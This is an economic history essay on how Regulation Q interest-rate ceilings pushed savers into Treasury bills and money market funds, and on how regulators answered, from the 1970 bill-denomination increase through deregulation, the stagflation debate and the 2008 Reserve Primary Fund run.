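Many depositors used the Eurodollar market for reasons unrelated to Regulation Q. Governments in eastern Europe still worried about confiscation. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, also preferred the Eurodollar market and deposited large sums there in 1973 and again in the late 1970s. By 1980, as Carlson and Wheelock describe, the markets for Eurodollars and for negotiable certificates were closely integrated, and a large bank could move between them as costs changed. But both were wholesale markets, so a household with $1,000 in a savings account could not use either.

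## How money market funds replaced capped accounts

In the 1960s, the one good way for households to get around the ceilings was to buy Treasury bills from the government. Until March 1970, the Treasury sold new bills in units of $1,000 and $5,000, and a saver could order them from a Federal Reserve Bank without paying a commission. The economist Donald Mullineaux described the procedure in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *New England Economic Review* (1973). Professional bidders at the weekly auction had to name a price, and a bad guess cost them money. Anyone who wanted $200,000 or less could order by form or letter without naming a price, and paid the average of the successful bids.

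Few people bothered while bills paid little more than a savings account. In 1966 three-month bills averaged 0.95 points above the ceiling on bank savings deposits. In the second half of 1969 the gap averaged 3.38 points, and small orders poured in. Mullineaux estimated that a slight widening of the gap drew nearly six times as much money into six-month bills in 1969–70 as the same widening had in 1966. The outflow from deposits became significant, he thought, at a gap of about two points. (The dollar amounts behind his ratio seem to contain a slip in their units. They imply that raising the ceiling by one point would have removed $4.3 billion from each auction, whereas he puts the effect at almost $50 million. The ratio comes out the same either way.)

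The Treasury then closed this route by raising the price of the smallest bill from $1,000 to $10,000. It announced the change on 25 February 1970, starting with the auction of 2 March. It argued that small orders were overtaxing the market and cost $15 to $20 each to process. On a three-month $1,000 bill, that is equivalent to an extra 6 to 8 per cent in annual interest.

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), was not convinced. GAO's *Raise in Minimum Denomination of Treasury Bills* traces the figure mainly to a rough study of one auction, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that handling 666 orders from individuals cost $9,846, or $14.78 each. The total included $1,216 in pay for staff who answered questions from the public, plus $1.67 in other costs for each dollar of that pay. Many of the people who asked questions may have gone on to buy through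 a bank or broker. Excluding both the pay and the costs added to it lowers the cost to about $9.90 an order.

The Treasury also wanted to increase the supply of mortgage money, as it said in the headline of its 1970 press release, *Treasury raises minimum bill denomination in move boosting Housing Mortgage Fund Supply*. Savers were taking money out of thrifts, which financed housing, to buy bills, though the Treasury conceded that the sums were small by its own standards. The higher minimum helped keep small savers in capped accounts, and it lasted until 10 August 1998, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FAQs Concerning the Minimum for Marketable Issues*.

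Small orders fell steeply in March 1970 and then slowly rose again. Mullineaux thought some savers were pooling their money to reach $10,000. That year AT&T and Sears Roebuck also announced plans to sell small notes to their own customers. They postponed the plans only because market rates fell.

### How a fund worked

A money market fund pooled savers' money as a business. It is a mutual fund, a company that sells shares to the public and invests the proceeds, and it holds only short-term debt. The minimum purchases for this debt were large. Commercial paper usually required at least $100,000, bankers' acceptances (short-term debts that a bank guarantees) required $25,000 to $50,000, and Treasury bills by then required $10,000. If 200 savers had $1,000 each, none of them could buy any of these alone, but a fund could pool their $200,000 and buy one $100,000 certificate of deposit and ten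 Treasury bills.

The best account of the early funds is *Money Market Mutual Funds* (summer 1979), by Cook and Duffield, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. It dates the $10,000 minimum for Treasury bills to 1969, a year too early. Most funds set a minimum first investment of between $500 and $5,000 and charged no sales fee. They deducted their expenses from income instead, at 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of assets a year, and about 0.6 per cent at the largest funds.

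This made it less expensive for small savers to leave capped accounts. A saver who bought a small lot of securities through a dealer might pay a fixed fee of $20, which was more than $1,000 could earn in three months at rates below 8 per cent. In a fund charging 0.6 per cent, the same saver paid $6 a year and a treasurer with $1 million paid $6,000, so the size of the balance hardly affected whether switching was worthwhile. A small saver gained whenever the fund's yield after expenses exceeded the ceiling by enough to justify the paperwork.

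Fund managers also tried to make their funds feel like bank accounts, mainly by keeping the share price at one dollar. Suppose a fund pays $990,000 for a bill that will repay $1 million in 60 days. Under the amortized cost method, the fund counts one-sixtieth of the $10,000 gain, about $167, as income each day and credits it to shareholders after expenses. Each share stays at $1 on the books, and the investor's balance grows much as it would in a savings account.

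The $1 share price can differ slightly from the value of the assets behind it. If market rates jump, the bill would sell for less than its value on the books, and shareholders who cash in at $1 would leave the remaining shareholders with the loss. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, objected to using the method for debts with more than 60 days to run (SEC (1977)). Some funds agreed instead to round the market value of a share to the nearest cent, which gives $1.00 as long as the assets behind the share are worth at least 99.5 cents and less than 100.5. One of these funds lost a $44 million client that found even this too uncertain.

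Most funds let shareholders write checks for $500 or more, but Cook and Duffield found that people hardly used the funds for payments. Between July 1977 and April 1979, fund shares turned over three to four times a year, while demand deposits turned over at least 128 times. The funds discouraged frequent withdrawals, which cost them money. At one small fund, turnover passed 100 because a single company was paying its bills from it. The fund asked the company to stop, and turnover fell to 2 within a month. So the funds competed far more with savings accounts than with checking accounts.

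None of this broke Regulation Q, because it applied to the interest banks paid on deposits. Funds were generally corporations or business trusts, according to an SEC staff report (SEC (1981)), and they came under securities law. Their investors owned part of a portfolio and received whatever it earned, less expenses. A fund could report what it had paid over the past week or year, but it promised no future rate, so there was nothing to cap. Investors gave up federal deposit insurance in exchange for these uncapped returns.

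Much of the money went back to the banks, because funds were large buyers of domestic and Eurodollar certificates of deposit. By 1973 the Federal Reserve had suspended the ceilings on large domestic certificates but kept them on small deposits, which gave the funds something to buy at market rates. A saver could take $1,000 out of a passbook account at a capped rate, and a fund could pool it with the same amount from 99 other people and lend the total to the same bank at the higher market rate.

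### The Reserve Fund

Bruce Bent and Henry Brown started the first money market fund, the Reserve Fund, in New York. They had both worked for TIAA-CREF, which manages pensions for teachers. Explaining the idea in an interview with Pizzani (2003), *Money Fund Inventor Bent Offers Insurance*, Bent recalled that in 1969 Treasury bills paid 8.5 per cent while Regulation Q capped savings accounts at 5.25 per cent. The 5.25 per cent figure seems to be a later ceiling. Banks could pay only 4 per cent on savings deposits in 1969, so the gap was wider than he remembered.

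Sources disagree about when the fund began, partly because they date different events. Pizzani gives 1970, which probably refers to the founding of the business. Financial History (2011) includes a preliminary prospectus dated 1971 (a fund circulates this document while waiting for permission to sell shares). The Christian Science Monitor's *Money markets find fans at 30* (2001) puts the launch on 8 October 1971. But Cook and Duffield say the public could first buy shares in 1972, as does a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Crane Data. The article adds that the SEC had held up the application for months. Most likely, the company was founded in 1970, the prospectus dates from 1971 and public sales began in 1972, or in October 1971 at the earliest.

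Hardly anyone invested at first. Bent and Brown had taken out second mortgages on their homes to pay for the venture, and a favorable article in the *New York Times* in January 1973 rescued them. Brokers and bankers had objected to the idea, but interest rates were probably the bigger obstacle. The gap in rates that had inspired Bent closed while he and Brown were getting ready. By Mullineaux's figures, three-month bills paid an average of just 0.04 percentage points more than the savings ceiling in 1971, which would not have covered a fund's expenses.

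### A slow start and a surge

The gap reopened in 1973 and 1974, and other firms copied the Reserve Fund. Money market funds held 0.2 per cent of the mutual fund industry's assets at the end of 1973 and 7.2 per cent a year later, according to the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade association. There were about 35 funds by the end of 1975, but growth then stopped for two years.

The table compares the funds' assets with savers' incentive to move into them, measured as the gap between the funds' yield and 5.25 per cent, the ceiling on savings accounts at thrifts until mid-1979. The yield is Cook and Duffield's estimate for the five largest funds, after expenses. The asset figure for 1974 comes from the Investment Company Institute, the one for September 1977 from Reason's *The New Money Market* and the one for January 1980 from congressional testimony by a Federal Reserve governor,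 Partee (1980). The other asset figures come from Cook and Duffield.

| Date | Fund assets ($ billion) | Fund yield (%) | Rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1974 | 2.4 | – | – |
| December 1975 | Just under 4 | 5.41 | +0.16 |
| December 1976 | 3 to 4 | 4.10 | −1.15 |
| September 1977 | 3.3 | 5.65 | +0.40 |
| May 1979 | More than 16.5 | 9.28 (April) | +4.03 |
| January 1980 | Nearly 50 | – | – |

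The figure for May 1979 is a minimum because it includes only funds run by stockbrokers, which held roughly $10 billion, and funds open only to institutions, which held $6.5 billion.

From September 1977 to January 1980, money market funds grew about fifteenfold, doubling roughly every seven months. They later passed $100 billion, according to Reason. By Koch's measure, the interest rate ceilings were also most restrictive in these years. Time's *The Savings Revolution* reported average fund yields of about 16 per cent, and a Houston lawyer told the magazine that his fund paid three times what a savings account would.

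Inflows grew unevenly as the gap widened. When the gap reached about one percentage point, in late 1977 and early 1978, the funds took in an average of $0.5 billion a month. By the middle of 1978 the gap had doubled, but the monthly inflow had barely changed. Rates rose again in the autumn, the gap went past four points, and by January 1979 the inflow was more than $2 billion a month.

Mullineaux had found a similar pattern in Treasury bills a decade earlier, with savers responding far more strongly once the gap passed about two percentage points. But these are only two episodes, and in both, savers were hearing about the product from newspapers and neighbors while the gap widened. In 1978, brokers were also signing up their existing customers. Some of the apparent threshold may therefore reflect people learning that the product existed.

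### Gifts, NOW accounts and overnight sweeps

Banks had their own ways of paying more than the rules allowed. The oldest was to give depositors goods and services, which economists call implicit interest. A bank that could not pay interest on a checking account could process the customer's checks below cost, and a bank already paying the maximum on savings could offer an umbrella to anyone opening an account. Gifts and cheap checking mostly suited households, whose balances were too small for anything better. Companies received more, including lines of credit and help managing cash.

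Implicit interest, meaning the gifts and free services banks offered depositors, is a poor substitute for interest paid in cash. Customers can't spend a gift such as an umbrella, and free checking is worth most to people who write a lot of checks, who don't necessarily have the largest balances. Banks could keep some depositors this way when market rates were one percentage point above the cap. In 1979 the gap was much wider, and the gifts and services would have had to be worth far more to make up for it.

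Before NOW accounts, households had to choose between earning interest on their money and writing checks on it. Savings banks began letting customers write a negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW), which works like a check but counts legally as an instruction to withdraw savings. Federal Reserve History describes commercial banks doing something similar by automating transfers between a customer's savings and checking accounts. Both methods got around the ban on demand-deposit interest, but the savings ceiling still limited what the accounts could pay, so a NOW account could not match a money market fund yielding 9 per cent.

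Large companies used overnight sweeps. A company had to keep some money in its checking account as payment for the bank's services, but anything above that was idle. At the end of the day, the bank sold the company a government security for the spare cash and agreed to buy it back the next morning for slightly more, which is called a repurchase agreement. On $5 million at 9 per cent, the company would earn $1,250 a night. This served the same purpose as interest, but the ban didn't apply because the company had legally bought and sold a security and held no deposit overnight.

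Money market funds could not easily replace repurchase agreements for companies investing cash for one or two nights. Cook and Duffield found that fund yields in 1978 and early 1979 were almost the same as the rates on repurchase agreements, and funds were probably cheaper to use. But 39 of the 61 funds they surveyed handled orders in a way that cost the investor a day's dividend, too large a loss on such a short investment. The companies that did use funds tended to be smaller, and some could not meet the minimum for a repurchase agreement.

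### Did the ceilings create the funds?

Cook and Duffield thought Regulation Q was about half the explanation for money market funds. Savers could not get a market rate at the bank and could no longer buy a small Treasury bill, so they bought fund shares. If that were the full explanation, the funds should have appealed mainly to small savers and shrunk when the ceilings ended. In Cook and Duffield's view, pooling short-term money also has advantages of its own, such as lower costs, less risk from any one borrower and easy withdrawals, and some investors would have wanted it under any rules.

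Their best evidence is who owned the shares. A survey by the Investment Company Institute at the end of 1978 found that institutions held 54 per cent of fund shares by value. Between half and three-quarters of that belonged to the trust departments of banks, which manage money for estates, families and pension plans. Trust departments therefore held about 27 to 40 per cent of the total, and most of them had enough money to buy bills and certificates directly.

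Trust departments could also pool their clients' short-term money in-house, and larger departments were more likely to do so. Among national banks, 65 per cent of trust departments with more than $1 billion had such a pool, against 10 per cent of those with $100 million to $500 million and none of the 960 smallest. This is what we would expect if pooling saves money only on a large scale and smaller departments used money market funds to get it. Regulation also played a part, because New York, whose banks held 29 per cent of all trust assets, had reporting rules that made one common type of in-house pool impractical until mid-1979. Some of the trust money was therefore in the funds to avoid those rules rather than Regulation Q.

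The evidence on individuals is weaker. In the funds that gave details, the average individual account was $11,905. Cook and Duffield infer that many of these people could have afforded a $10,000 Treasury bill and must have wanted something else from the fund. But a few large accounts can raise an average considerably, so most of the holders may have had less than $10,000. Someone with $11,905 could buy one bill and have $1,905 left over, but would have to sell the whole bill to get any more cash.

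Cook and Duffield's argument is stronger for stockbrokers' customers. Merrill Lynch ran the largest fund, and 98 per cent of the fund's shareholders were already clients of the firm. When these people sold stocks, they needed somewhere to keep the cash until they bought something else, which is a good reason to use a fund even if banks can pay any rate. However, the alternative was often a savings account, so a bank free to pay 9 per cent would probably have kept some of this money too.

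Through 1976 and the first half of 1977, the funds' assets barely fell even though they yielded less than a savings account, at worst by more than a percentage point. This gives some support to the pooling explanation, because investors who cared only about earning more than the ceiling rate should have left. Some may not have noticed the lower yields, but trust departments seem unlikely to have missed them.

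The surge is harder to explain without the ceilings. Cook and Duffield estimated that trust departments held about $14.3 billion that might suit the funds, and at least half of it was already in them by mid-1979, leaving perhaps $7 billion to come. Total fund assets then rose from under $50 billion in January 1980 to more than $100 billion. Even if their estimate was low by half, most of the new money must have come from other investors. Large companies are an unlikely source, since they could buy money market securities directly and had shown little interest in the funds. Households are the most likely source, since they had the fewest ways to earn a market rate.

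Inflation and the rate ceiling together pushed savers out of banks. Inflation certainly caused much of the rise in market rates, and without it the ceiling would have stayed as harmless as it was in the 1940s. But savers left because the ceiling stopped banks from matching those rates. Had there been no ceiling, banks would simply have paid more for deposits. I see no way to say how much each cause contributed.

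Cheaper computing may explain why nobody started a money market fund earlier, even though mutual funds for stocks and bonds were decades old by 1970. Money market funds have many more transactions per investor, and Cook and Duffield suggest, but do not test, that the paperwork was too expensive until computing costs fell in the late 1960s and the 1970s. This can't explain why the funds' growth stalled in 1976 and resumed in 1978, because computing kept getting cheaper throughout. A simpler explanation for the late start is that before the late 1960s, the gap between market rates and the capped rates on savings accounts was usually too small to make a fund worth starting, and savers who wanted Treasury bills could buy them for $1,000.

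Cook and Duffield correctly predicted that money market funds would survive whatever happened to Regulation Q. The funds' growth after the last savings ceilings lapsed in 1986 shows that they did not depend entirely on the ceilings. Their assets reached $1 trillion in 1997 and more than $2 trillion in 2001, according to the Christian Science Monitor, and peaked at $3.8 trillion around 2008, according to the Manhattan Institute.

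The funds' growth after 1986 is weaker evidence about their origins than it looks. By then they had customers, computers and brokers' networks, and these advantages could sustain them even if they might never have been enough to get them started. Banks also still could not pay interest on business checking accounts, so companies had a reason throughout those years to hold spare cash outside banks.

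## How regulators replied, from 1966 to today

By 1978, when money market funds took off, regulators had spent twelve years responding to savers who left capped accounts. From 1980 they began to remove the ceilings and let banks copy the products that had drawn savers away. The table gives the dates of the main changes to deposit rules.

| Date | Change | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| September 1966 | Ceilings on thrift deposits | Extended |
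| September 1969 | Reserve requirement on additional Eurodollar borrowing | Extended |
| June 1970 | No ceiling on certificates of $100,000 or more, 30 to 89 days | Relaxed |
| August 1970 (announced) | Reserve requirement on commercial paper sold by banks' affiliates | Extended |
| May 1973 | No ceiling on longer certificates of $100,000 or more | Relaxed |
| July 1973 | No ceiling on four-year certificates of $1,000 or more | Relaxed, then reversed in November |
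| January 1974 | NOW accounts in Massachusetts and New Hampshire | Relaxed in two states |
| June 1978 | Six-month certificates tied to the Treasury bill rate | Relaxed |
| July 1979 | Small-saver certificates | Relaxed |
| March 1980 | Special deposit on the growth of money market funds | Extended, then dropped in July |
| March 1980 | Law to phase out ceilings by 1986 | Repealed in stages |
| December 1981 | International banking facilities | Substitute brought onshore |
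| December 1982 | Money market deposit accounts | Substitute offered by banks |
| July 2011 | Interest allowed on demand deposits | Repealed |

### Extending the rules

The 1966 law stopped banks and thrifts from bidding against each other for deposits. According to Federal Reserve History, it required slightly higher ceilings for thrifts than for banks, to keep money flowing into housing. That protected thrifts from banks, but savers now faced capped rates at both, while Treasury bills had no cap. Congress meant the law as an emergency measure but renewed it year after year.

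The 1969 reserve requirement made London dollars more expensive but did not forbid them. A bank had to hold reserves of 10 per cent against borrowing from its foreign branches above a base level, so any additional money it borrowed in London at 10 per cent interest cost 11.1 per cent per usable dollar. In July 1969 banks were already also raising money through repurchase agreements, from foreign lenders other than their own branches, and from commercial paper sold by affiliated companies, which did not count as a deposit.

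The Federal Reserve took another year to put a reserve requirement on the commercial paper, which it announced in *Board will apply 5 per cent reserve requirements* (1970). By then it had suspended the ceiling on short-term large certificates, so banks needed commercial paper much less.

The Board raised the reserve requirement on Eurodollars to 20 per cent in January 1971, then cut it in stages to 4 per cent by 1975 and to zero in August 1978. The Federal Reserve Board's *Change in reserve requirements to make it more attractive for member banks* (1978) announced the last cut. The dollar was falling, and the Board wanted banks to borrow more in London, which it had tried to discourage nine years earlier.

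Regulators tried to restrain money market funds directly only once, in 1980. They relied on a law Congress had passed in December 1969, which covered Eurodollar reserves and bank-related commercial paper and also allowed the president to authorize credit controls. The Federal Reserve Board's annual report for 1969 lists all of these powers. President Carter used the credit powers on 14 March 1980, when inflation was near 15 per cent. Schreft, in *Credit Controls*, classes such programs as a form of price control, so the government was responding to the escape from one price control by imposing another.

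Under the program, lenders had to place 15 per cent of any growth in certain consumer loans in a special deposit at the Federal Reserve, as Dallas Fed (1980) explained to banks in its district. Money market funds faced a similar rule. *The President's Authority to Regulate Extensions of Credit*, a government legal opinion, describes a deposit that earned no interest and was a percentage of the fund's growth. That percentage was also 15, measured from the fund's assets on 14 March. The yield on new money was therefore

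y × (1 − k),

where y is the market yield and k is the share held in the special deposit. If the market paid 15 per cent, new money earned 12.75 per cent before expenses.

That yield was still more than twice what a savings account could pay. The special deposit would have had to take about 63 per cent of new money to bring the yield down to the 5.5 per cent ceiling at thrifts. Under the levy, a fund's growth would dilute its existing shareholders' yield, so fund companies closed funds to newcomers and opened near-identical ones for them.

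The Federal Reserve halved the requirement in May and dropped it in July, after the economy had fallen into recession. Money market funds held about $76 billion at the end of 1980, by the Investment Company Institute's count, up from nearly $50 billion in January. The requirement may have slowed their growth for a few weeks, but it was too small and short-lived to have sent many savers back to banks.

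### Relaxing the ceilings

The Federal Reserve first gave up a ceiling in an emergency, after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in June 1970 and defaulted on its commercial paper. Other companies suddenly had trouble selling theirs and needed bank loans instead. To let banks raise the money, the Board suspended the ceiling on large certificates of deposit maturing in 30 to 89 days. By the end of the year, banks had won back roughly the amount of large certificates they had lost in 1969.

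Regulators first relaxed the rate ceilings for small savers in July 1973, when they allowed banks and thrifts to sell four-year certificates of $1,000 or more at any interest rate. Banks drew deposits away from thrifts, the thrifts complained to Congress, and by November the certificates had a ceiling again. Households could now see that large depositors received market rates and they did not, but this took several more years to become a political problem.

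The regulators' most important patch was the six-month money market certificate of June 1978, whose ceiling moved with the Treasury bill rate. *The Financial Origins of the Rise and Fall of American Inflation* (Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl, 2021) reports that the certificates paid 8.3 per cent in their first quarter and 9.3 per cent in the next, compared with about 5 per cent under the old ceilings.

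Within a year, they held 22 per cent of all savings and small time deposits. By the last quarter of 1980 the share, including the small-saver certificates that regulators had added in 1979, was 48 per cent, or $462 billion, about six times what money market funds held. Much of this money came from capped accounts, presumably often at the same bank or thrift, so the institutions kept deposits they might otherwise have lost but paid far more interest on them.

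Contrary to the usual account, the ceilings still held for ordinary depositors when regulators began to dismantle them. Savers could already avoid them through money market funds, but most had not yet done so. The funds held less than $10 billion in mid-1978, when regulators created the new certificates. Drechsler and colleagues calculate that negative real returns (interest after inflation) on savings and small time deposits cost households the equivalent of 4 per cent of consumption in 1979.

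Patching also made the rules complicated. *Financial Market Deregulation*, a 1984 chapter by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, counts ceilings on two kinds of account in 1965 and on 24 by 1979. The council thought these adjustments had done little to stop the outflow. That seems too harsh on the 1978 certificate, but it was fair about many of the other changes, which still left depositors a reason to move their money whenever market rates rose.

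### Who defended the ceilings

Economists and official commissions had been recommending repeal for years. Brewer (1980) counts at least five studies between 1961 and 1975 that proposed many of the reforms Congress finally adopted. The Hunt Commission, which President Nixon appointed, recommended removing the ceilings gradually, with standby powers in case thrifts had serious trouble raising money.

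Federal Reserve History reports that large banks supported repealing the ceilings because they wanted to compete for sophisticated investors' money. Small banks and thrifts tended to oppose repeal, as did realtors, builders and labor groups that depended on mortgage lending. The thrifts' regulators defended the ceilings, while the banks' regulators opposed them. Governor Partee of the Federal Reserve called for a phase-out in 1976.

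Thrifts had good reason to be afraid. Suppose one has $100 million in mortgages, fixed at 8.5 per cent for decades, and $95 million in deposits costing 5.5 per cent. It earns $8.5 million a year and pays depositors $5.2 million, leaving $3.3 million for staff, branches and profit. If deposits cost 11.3 per cent, the average rate Drechsler and colleagues report for late 1981, it pays depositors $10.7 million and loses $2.2 million before paying for staff or branches.

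Dann and James, in a 1982 study cited by Drechsler and colleagues, estimated that shares in savings and loans fell 7 to 10 per cent more than market movements would explain around the introduction of money market certificates in 1978. The ceilings on deposit rates had helped thrifts carry long mortgages but had not removed the risk of holding them. The industry lost about $4.6 billion in 1981.

The public argument for the ceilings was that holding down deposit rates would hold down mortgage rates. The Council of Economic Advisers found little evidence of lower mortgage rates. It also pointed out that disintermediation made the supply of mortgages more erratic, although the ceilings were meant to steady it.

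### How small savers broke the deadlock

The 1978 certificate required a $10,000 deposit, so a household with that much could now earn a market rate at its local bank, while one with $2,000 was limited to a passbook account. Regulators had set looser ceilings for large deposits throughout the 1970s because they reasoned that large depositors could easily go elsewhere. Once millions of middle-class savers could get the better rate, treating small deposits differently seemed less prudent and more like penalizing poorer savers.

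Senator William Proxmire called Regulation Q "discrimination against small savers" at hearings in April 1979. President Carter called for repeal the following month, as did groups representing consumers and retired people. Repeal now had more sympathetic beneficiaries than the large banks that had mostly stood to gain from it before. The House leadership had also gained power over its committees earlier in the decade, so it could push the repeal bill past the groups that still opposed it.

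Congress also faced a legal deadline because of accounts that worked around the ban on paying interest on checking accounts. A savings bank in Worcester, Massachusetts, began offering these, called NOW accounts, in 1972. Local commercial banks sued and lost, then asked Congress to let them offer NOW accounts too. Congress tried to contain the accounts by authorizing them only in Massachusetts and New Hampshire from 1974. It had extended them to all of New England by 1976, and added New York in 1978 and New Jersey in 1979.

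In April 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that several similar products, including automatic transfers from savings to checking, lacked legal authority. Customers were already using them, and the court gave Congress until the end of the year to act. Congress passed a temporary law that expired on 31 March 1980. The small-saver campaign had made Congress willing to repeal the ceilings, and the court's ruling helps explain why it acted that spring.

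The Federal Reserve had its own reason to want a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Membership and Monetary Control*, a shrinking share of the money stock was subject to the Fed's reserve requirements, which raised doubts about its control over monetary policy. The resulting law allowed NOW accounts nationwide, gave thrifts wider lending powers, and put reserve requirements on all banks and thrifts. Kenneth Scott, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that the reserve provision was the largest expansion of federal regulation in that area since 1913.

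### Repeal and the accounts that replaced the ceilings

Carter signed the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act on 31 March 1980, seventeen days after announcing the levy on money market funds. The act created a committee of regulators to phase out the ceilings over six years, so that thrifts would have time to replace old mortgages with higher-interest ones.

Because of the delay, ordinary savings accounts still had ceilings when market rates reached record highs in 1981. The Council of Economic Advisers puts money market fund balances at $6.4 billion in 1978 and $150.9 billion in 1981, apparently leaving out funds open only to institutions. Most of this growth came after Congress had voted for repeal, so dating the end of the rule to 1980 would miss the period when it eroded most.

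Congress shortened the wait with the Garn–St Germain Act of October 1982, which required regulators to create an account that could compete directly with money market funds. Banks and thrifts began offering the new money market deposit account on 14 December. It had no interest ceiling, required a $2,500 minimum at first and allowed a few checks a month. It also came with federal deposit insurance, which the funds could not offer.

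Savers put more than $300 billion into the new accounts in about three months, more than the funds had ever held. The funds lost far less. Their assets fell from about $220 billion at the end of 1982 to $179 billion a year later, by the Investment Company Institute's count, with most of the decline in the first months. Even if all the money that left the funds had gone into the new accounts, it would have supplied only about a seventh of the total. Drechsler and colleagues note that many depositors moved money from certificates that already paid market rates.

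The accounts stopped the funds' growth only briefly, and fund assets had passed their 1982 level by the end of 1984. By then, however, savers no longer gave up much interest by keeping their money in a bank. At the end of 1983, fewer than a quarter of interest-bearing deposits were in accounts with ceilings, and the last ceilings lapsed in March 1986.

The new freedom also blurred the old boundaries between institutions. In 1984 the economist John Kareken found banks and savings and loans extremely hard to tell apart, except by legal details that meant little in practice (Kareken (1984), in *Bank Regulation and the Effectiveness of Open Market Operations*). Regulators had for years set a slightly higher ceiling for thrifts than for banks, but the distinction between the two was disappearing along with the ceilings.

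The Federal Reserve tried to bring Eurodollar business back to the United States. From December 1981 it let banks in the country open international banking facilities, separate sets of books for deposits from and loans to foreigners. These deposits were free of reserve requirements and interest ceilings, as in London. Much of the early business came from American banks' Caribbean branches, where it had often been little more than bookkeeping. US companies could not use the facilities, so their treasurers had no reason to bring dollars back from London.

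The ban on interest for demand deposits lasted another 25 years. Once households had NOW accounts, it affected only businesses, which could get around it with overnight sweeps. Federal Reserve staff had suggested repeal as early as 1977, but small banks valued the ban because it gave them cheap deposits that larger rivals could not openly bid for. Section 627 of the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, ended the ban in July 2011. Market rates were then close to zero, so hardly any money moved.

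### Did the ceilings cause the Great Inflation?

Inflation rose from about 2 per cent in 1965 to 14 per cent in 1980. Most economists blame the Federal Reserve for keeping policy too loose, and credit Paul Volcker, who became its chair in 1979, for ending it with very high interest rates. Drechsler and colleagues argued in 2021 that Regulation Q was responsible for the inflation instead.

In their account, the Federal Reserve raised rates, but the ceilings kept the increases from reaching savers. Savings were losing value, so households had more reason to spend. This spending pushed up prices, which lowered real returns further. Average real returns on savings and small time deposits fell to −5.8 per cent in 1979. After savers moved into the new certificates, returns recovered to 4.4 per cent by late 1981, and the incentive to spend disappeared.

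The timing partly fits. Quarterly inflation peaked at an annual rate of 15.8 per cent in early 1980 and fell to 7.5 per cent by the third quarter, before Volcker began his sustained tightening at the end of the year. But the decline also followed a sharp recession and the credit controls. The consumer price index then included mortgage interest costs, so a temporary fall in mortgage rates also lowered measured inflation. Inflation was back above 11 per cent in the fourth quarter.

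The more interesting evidence compares cities, which all had the same central bank but felt the ceilings differently:

| Comparison | Estimated effect on yearly inflation |
|---|---|
| Cities with more or fewer savings and loans, before ceilings covered these institutions in 1966 | Fully binding ceilings added 1.4 points |
| States with and without NOW accounts, 1974 to 1979 | NOW accounts lowered it by 1.2 points |
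| Cities where savers moved more or less money into the 1978 certificates | 10 points more take-up lowered it by 2.4 points |
| Cities with more or fewer savings and loans, on the eve of deregulation | 3.2 points higher with only savings and loans than with none |

In the third comparison, local inflation might have affected take-up, so Drechsler and colleagues predicted take-up from each city's share of small time deposits in 1975, three years before the certificates existed. The NOW comparison uses the fact that states received the accounts at different times, and it controls for local employment growth.

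These results are hard to dismiss, since national monetary policy cannot by itself explain why inflation differed between cities. But they are suspiciously large, because NOW accounts were checking accounts that paid only 5 per cent interest, and it would be surprising if they lowered a whole region's inflation by more than a point. New England also differed from the rest of the country in ways that employment growth may not capture, such as its dependence on heating oil.

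Estimating the effect on the whole country from differences between cities is harder still. Drechsler and colleagues estimate that inflation fell by 2.4 points for every 10 points of certificate take-up. They multiply this by a national take-up of 28 per cent and conclude that deregulation lowered inflation by 11 points, but the multiplication gives 6.7. Even the smaller figure assumes that a difference between two cities would be the same size if every city changed at once.

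The economist Scott Sumner rejected the whole approach in Econlib's *Hume, hockey sticks, and the great forgetting*. He argued that the Federal Reserve caused the inflation by creating too much money, and that high interest rates in the 1970s were a sign of inflation rather than of tight policy. American prices rose twentyfold between 1933 and 2020, after 150 years with almost no long-run increase. Regulation Q cannot explain that rise or the high inflation in many other countries in the 1970s. His argument is persuasive about the long run, but it does not account for the differences between American cities.

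The same three economists have since made a more limited claim. *Credit Crunches and the Great Stagflation* (Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl, 2026) argues that the ceilings affected the economy mainly through companies rather than savers. When market rates rose above the ceilings, banks lost deposits and cut lending. Companies that borrowed to pay for materials and wages faced higher costs, so they raised prices and produced less. This would help explain why inflation and recessions came together, which too much spending alone does not explain.

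*Banking Regulations and 1970s Stagflation* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of 459 manufacturing industries. The study found that a one-point increase in the gap between the federal funds rate and the Regulation Q ceiling led industries that relied on outside finance to raise prices by 1.9 per cent and cut output by 3.8 per cent, relative to industries that could finance themselves. The pattern held after controls for energy use and the cost of materials.

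Drechsler and colleagues concede that national data alone cannot separate this effect from other shocks, such as rising oil prices. They argue that oil cannot be the whole explanation, because inflation was already about 10 per cent when the first oil shock arrived in 1973. Their estimate for the whole economy also depends on their model's assumptions. Large companies could replace bank loans with commercial paper, as they did in 1969, so the damage probably fell mostly on companies too small to sell it.

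The 2026 paper makes a good case that the ceilings worsened the stagflation of the 1970s, but a much weaker one that they caused the inflation. Either way, the ceilings did harm because they were effective. If every saver and borrower had found a substitute in 1966, there would have been no credit crunch, and companies would have had no resulting costs to pass on to their customers.

### The funds come under rules of their own

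Money market funds remained after the ceilings ended, and regulators gradually wrote rules for them. In 1983 the SEC adopted Rule 2a-7, which let funds keep a steady $1 share price without each applying for permission. In return, they had to hold high-quality debt with an average maturity of no more than 120 days. If the market value of a share drifted more than half a cent from $1, the fund's board had to consider what to do.

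In September 2008 one fund drifted much further. The Reserve Primary Fund, run by the company that Bruce Bent had co-founded, had roughly $62 billion in assets, including $785 million of debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers. When Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September, that debt became nearly worthless. Spread evenly, the loss would have been about 1.3 cents a share, but investors who withdrew early received a full dollar a share, which left a larger loss for everyone else. The next day the fund cut its share price to 97 cents.

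In about a week, investors in other funds withdrew some $300 billion from prime funds, which lend to companies and banks. This left companies that depended on selling commercial paper to these funds short of cash. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed existing fund balances, and the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' assets. The guarantee lasted a year. It gave fund investors government protection, which savers a generation earlier had given up when they left insured deposits to earn more than Regulation Q allowed.

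The SEC then tightened the rules three times. In 2010 it cut the maximum average maturity of a fund's holdings to 60 days and required funds to hold enough cash and easily sold debt to meet a burst of withdrawals. In 2014 it required prime funds for institutions to let their share prices move with the market, and it allowed funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their liquid assets ran low.

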